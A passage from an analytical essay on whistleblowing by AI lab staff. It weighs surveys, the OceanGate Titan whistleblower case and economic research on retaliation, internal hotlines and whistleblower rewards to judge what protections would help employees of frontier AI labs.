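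The best-known researchers also have less to fear than most. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising Axios reporting, describes a small elite whose pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars and who have considerable freedom to talk about their work and the AI race. Their names appear at the top of the list of signatories and make the news, but may not reassure a contractor or a new hire on a visa.

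### Surveys of lab staff

A good anonymous survey could avoid many of these problems. AIWI, the nonprofit that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies, developed the most relevant one with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions, split between a five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension, cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results.

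AIWI's survey is hard to design because staff who fear retaliation won't answer unless they feel anonymous, but an anonymous survey can attract impostors. AIWI tries to catch them by controlling where it recruits, asking small questions that only an insider could answer, and removing inconsistent responses. It also promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, such as recording how long an answer took without recording who gave it, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to take part.

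The larger problem is that people choose whether to take part. Suppose 300 of a lab's 7,000 employees respond, and 240 say they don't trust the internal hotline. That is 80% of respondents, but the share of all staff who distrust it could be anywhere from 3.4% to 99%, depending on what the other 6,700 think. Answers from people who had never heard of AIWI would narrow that range far more than another 300 from its supporters. Every question is optional, including the one about where a person works, so the results may not show which lab has the problem, though AIWI says it doesn't intend to rank companies.

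For now, AIWI's claim that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies rests largely on interviews with insiders. AIWI has also collected sixteen cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It lists separately six better-known cases in which people eventually gave their names. The sixteen cases are evidence that some staff preferred a reporter's promise of secrecy to signing their names. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many others had a concern and told no one.

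*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity or vesting. Critics of the labs describe the same pressures.

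But the term "AI workers" could cover people at thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model, so the result may not reflect the experience of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. The question was also broader than the headline suggests. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count towards the 82%. Most people have probably held back an awkward comment at work, and it is hard to know how unusual AI workers are without asking people in other fields the same question.

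Surveys of AI researchers in general have the same limitation. Fortune (2026) compared Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These results are useful as history, but many respondents had never worked at a frontier lab, and the survey predates almost everything that worried staff in 2026. A 2024 report commissioned by the US government was more relevant because it relayed the concerns of lab employees. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that the report's co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". Conversations with employees can uncover problems that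 nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but they can't show how common those problems are.

Labs could survey nearly all their own staff, which no outside group can do, but they would still need to get honest answers. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20–41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a good rating, the employee rated a subject favourably and then raised a substantive concern about it. Even in the interviews, people softened their comments and limited how far they went. The sample is small and comes from one consulting firm, so the results may not hold for AI researchers. Still, a lab that reported 90% of its staff were happy with its hotline would need to show that it had also talked to them.

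## What whistleblower cases in other industries show

Nobody knows how often lab staff report dangers or what usually happens to those who do. Other industries have decades of whistleblower cases. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) used some of them to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate.

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, organisation, wrongdoing and motives. They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess,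 so many of their results are ranges. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, which gives 57–67%.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Half reported it inside the organisation first, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it.

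Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of cases, a grudge in at least 33% and a financial motive in 27%. They knew that whistleblowers like to present themselves as altruistic, so they compared several accounts of each case. But they classified all the remaining cases as "unclear" and none as lacking a moral motive. Most of the colleagues who kept quiet probably had consciences too, so the 87% figure doesn't explain why some people speak up. The obstacles are more informative. At least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, about as many as feared retaliation.

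### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

One of the 30 was David Lochridge, whose case is unusually well documented. In 2015 he began working for OceanGate, an American company that planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. He moved his family from Scotland and became director of marine operations. In February 2016 he signed an agreement to keep company information confidential and never disparage its products. The terms appear in a draft lawsuit in the case file of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that handles many whistleblower complaints.

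Lochridge's doubts began that summer, when OceanGate stopped working with a university laboratory and took over the design itself, according to BBC News' *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. Nobody had built a deep-diving submersible from carbon fibre before. When the hull arrived, he saw gaps in it and layers coming apart. He also learned that no independent body would certify the vessel. He kept raising these problems, and in January 2018 the chief executive, Stockton Rush, asked him to inspect Titan. Lochridge sent the directors a written report. The next day Rush and several others argued with him about it for two hours, and the company dismissed him.

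OceanGate described the meeting differently. In the draft lawsuit, it said that Lochridge was not an engineer, would not accept the lead engineer's answers and refused to authorise any crewed test without a scan of the hull. The company preferred to test in stages and use acoustic sensors to detect damage. If its engineers had been right, it would have had a reasonable case for replacing a director who was blocking its main project.

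Lochridge complained to OSHA on 6 February, attaching his report and his dismissal letter. His emails with OSHA show he worried about whether the law protected permanent residents. He also pointed out that the manufacturer had certified the viewport to only 1,000 metres, while OceanGate intended to take passengers to 4,000. More than two weeks later, the investigator was still looking for a law that covered Lochridge and asked whether he counted as a "seaman". OSHA accepted the case under a law protecting seamen, and in March it told him it had notified the Coast Guard.

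OceanGate told Lochridge to drop his OSHA complaint, and in July it sued him and his wife. A draft of the suit accused him of taking trade secrets and of manufacturing a reason to be fired just after he got permanent residence. It demanded at least $23,767, which matches his $7,500 relocation payment plus $16,267 in immigration lawyers' fees. The head of another submersible company paid much of his legal costs for a while, according to Business Insider. Eight months after he complained, a caseworker told him that OSHA hadn't started investigating and that 11 cases were ahead of his (Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented*). The couple gave up late in 2018, when Lochridge withdrew his complaint and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Neither side paid the other.

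OSHA had emailed the Coast Guard about the complaint, but the employee it wrote to had moved to another job and the message never got through. OceanGate later found a crack in the hull, replaced it and began taking passengers to the Titanic in 2021. In June 2023 Titan imploded, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

The disaster supports Lochridge's main argument, which was about testing. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that OceanGate had never validated the properties of the hull it built, and that the acoustic system didn't work as intended on the last dive. The hull that failed was not the one Lochridge had inspected, so the disaster doesn't show that every fault he listed was dangerous. The US Coast Guard called OSHA's slow handling of his complaint a missed opportunity for the government to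 step in. OSHA answered that it investigates retaliation and that the vessel's safety was the Coast Guard's responsibility.

Lochridge's report gave later investigators a dated record of what OceanGate's directors had been told, but he still lost his job and the dives continued. An experienced adviser might have suggested also sending the report directly to the Coast Guard and checking that someone there had read it.

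### How famous cases mislead

Beri and Baker write that their sample contains only successful reports. Lochridge's report is hard to call successful, since OceanGate carried on for five years after it. He became famous because the submersible Titan imploded. If it had made a hundred safe dives, he would be very unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Such lists therefore leave out most warnings that turned out to be wrong, and many correct ones that managers quietly dealt with.

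Journalists are more interested in a whistleblower's report when it exposes a scandal, and also when it ruins the whistleblower. This invented example shows how the figures change if the most famous cases tend to have both features.

| Invented outcome | Reports | Chance of becoming famous | Famous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report succeeds, employer punishes the person | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Report succeeds, no punishment | 200 | 2% | 4 |
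| Report fails, employer punishes the person | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Report fails, no punishment | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |

Of all 1,000 reports, 30% succeed and 30% lead to punishment. Among the 19 famous cases, both figures are 74%. Someone who read only about the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often whistleblowing succeeds and how often it leads to punishment.

Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous cases and think it explains why so few of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. They defend some of their other results, such as the tendency to move from internal to external reports, by pointing to similar patterns in studies that didn't select for fame. This supports those results but not the retaliation rate. The sample is also so small, at 30 cases, that even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

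### Retaliation in larger samples

One way to reduce this problem is to start with the wrongdoing and then look for whoever exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. After removing smaller companies and suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, and they read about 800 news articles on each. They credit The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, for example, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called its whistleblower. Among the frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

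Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly. People often quote this figure without mentioning that it describes only 17 employees, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group, people who had sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep 15–30% of any money recovered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% described no retaliation. These figures rely on the employees' own allegations, and people whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem had little reason to sue, so retaliation is probably much less common among everyone who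 reports a concern.

The longer-term damage to whistleblowers' careers was smaller than the famous cases suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual incomes were about $5,500 to $6,500 (7–9%) lower, even ten years later. But the researchers had no data on individual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This method would miss a large pay cut if the person stayed in the same home. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52% found an equal or better job next, usually after about a year, but people whose careers never recovered may not have kept a profile.

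Dyck and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. People are more likely to speak up if they expect to fare reasonably well, so colleagues who stayed silent might have suffered more had they spoken than those who did. This matters when using averages to reassure lab staff, because a researcher on a visa with most of their savings in unvested shares may have good reason to stay silent.

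### Evidence on internal hotlines

Most whistleblower reports never reach a court or a newspaper. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from the hotline provider NAVEX. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety and less than 1% concerned accounting.

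Companies that received more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier draft, Stubben and Welch reported that hotline use one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, was associated with 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over three years and 20.4% less paid to settle them.

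This result is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more of them should have faced more lawsuits. But the result doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The companies that used their hotlines more did tend to be more profitable and better governed.

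AI labs can also use the figures as a rough benchmark. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). At that rate, a lab with 7,000 staff would receive about 115 reports a year, most of them probably about personnel. If it received only five, it would have reason to check whether staff knew about the hotline and trusted it.

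### Whether rewards attract bad reports

Critics of whistleblower rewards fear that they encourage weak or self-interested claims and lead employees to bypass their companies. Dyck and colleagues tested the first fear in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Frivolous lawsuits were less common there than in other industries, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. That gap persisted after the researchers accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. But healthcare staff may differ from staff in other industries in other ways, such as feeling responsible for patients.

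Dey and colleagues had a better way to isolate the effect of money. Three appeals-court rulings, made at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the parts of the country those courts covered. The researchers could therefore compare changes in lawsuits there with changes elsewhere over the same period. In a sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits, they found that higher rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim, and the share of claims it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Those shares should have fallen if most of the extra claims had been baseless.

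They also found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had reported internally first. Stubben and Welch provide a little evidence to the contrary, since accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after Congress introduced rewards for tips to the SEC in 2010. That might mean some people took their complaints to the SEC instead, or just that personnel complaints grew faster.

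In these data, protection from dismissal did less than rewards to get employees to expose fraud. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened that protection, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. The numbers are small and auditors became much more active at the same time, so the law may still have helped. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit to someone whose colleagues shun them and who will never be promoted.

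Newspapers tend to report the largest rewards. The three settled cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample paid an average of $46.7 million, while Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000. Ignoring interest, that would cover about 21 years of the income loss they estimated. But half of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers interviewed for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reported stress-related health problems, as Beri and Baker note. Many also thought the money didn't match what they had sacrificed, according to Bankhead (2010).

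### What carries over to AI labs

Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay people a share of any penalty that results from their report. They suggest more than the 10–30% that the SEC pays, because lab staff may be giving up lucrative careers. But a report about lawful conduct leads to no penalty, so it would earn no reward. Even when a lab has broken the law, the reward may be too small to make up for losing the job. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. An engineer with $300,000 of shares vesting each year would lose $600,000 if fired two years before the last of them vested.

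The evidence that rewards don't attract junk tips also comes from fraud cases, where officials can compare an invoice with what the company delivered and reject the claim if the two match. Even so, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. An AI office that received 200 letters predicting that the next model would escape human control couldn't sort them in the same way. Many would be sincere, but officials would have no comparable records to check them against.

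Some AI reports would be much more like fraud reports. If a lab falsely told regulators that it had run a test, the missing log would be good evidence. Lochridge's complaint falls between that and a forecast of catastrophe. Few binding rules covered Titan, and nobody could calculate when its hull would fail, but he could point to visible gaps in the material and to a viewport certified for a quarter of the planned depth. A researcher worried about a new model will be easier to take seriously if they give similar details, such as the name of a safeguard, the result it needed to achieve and the result it got.

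Lab staff who blow the whistle may find another job more easily than most whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos report in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that the financial costs fell mostly on rank-and-file employees, while managers lost little. Well-known AI researchers would probably fare more like the managers. But only a few companies train frontier models, and Beri and Baker stress how closely staff at these companies know one another. Of the False Claims Act whistleblowers with online profiles, 42% eventually worked in a different industry. An AI researcher who changed industries would still earn a good living, but might have to give up the work they cared about.

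Beri and Baker's other proposals depend less on the comparison with fraud. They want people to be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website, although anonymity will be harder to preserve at a lab than at the organisations in their cases, which had a median of about 38,000 employees. They suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, which could help lab staff on work visas. They also propose an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds to report. Lochridge could have used such a service in February 2018, when he and his investigator were trying to establish whether he was a seaman.
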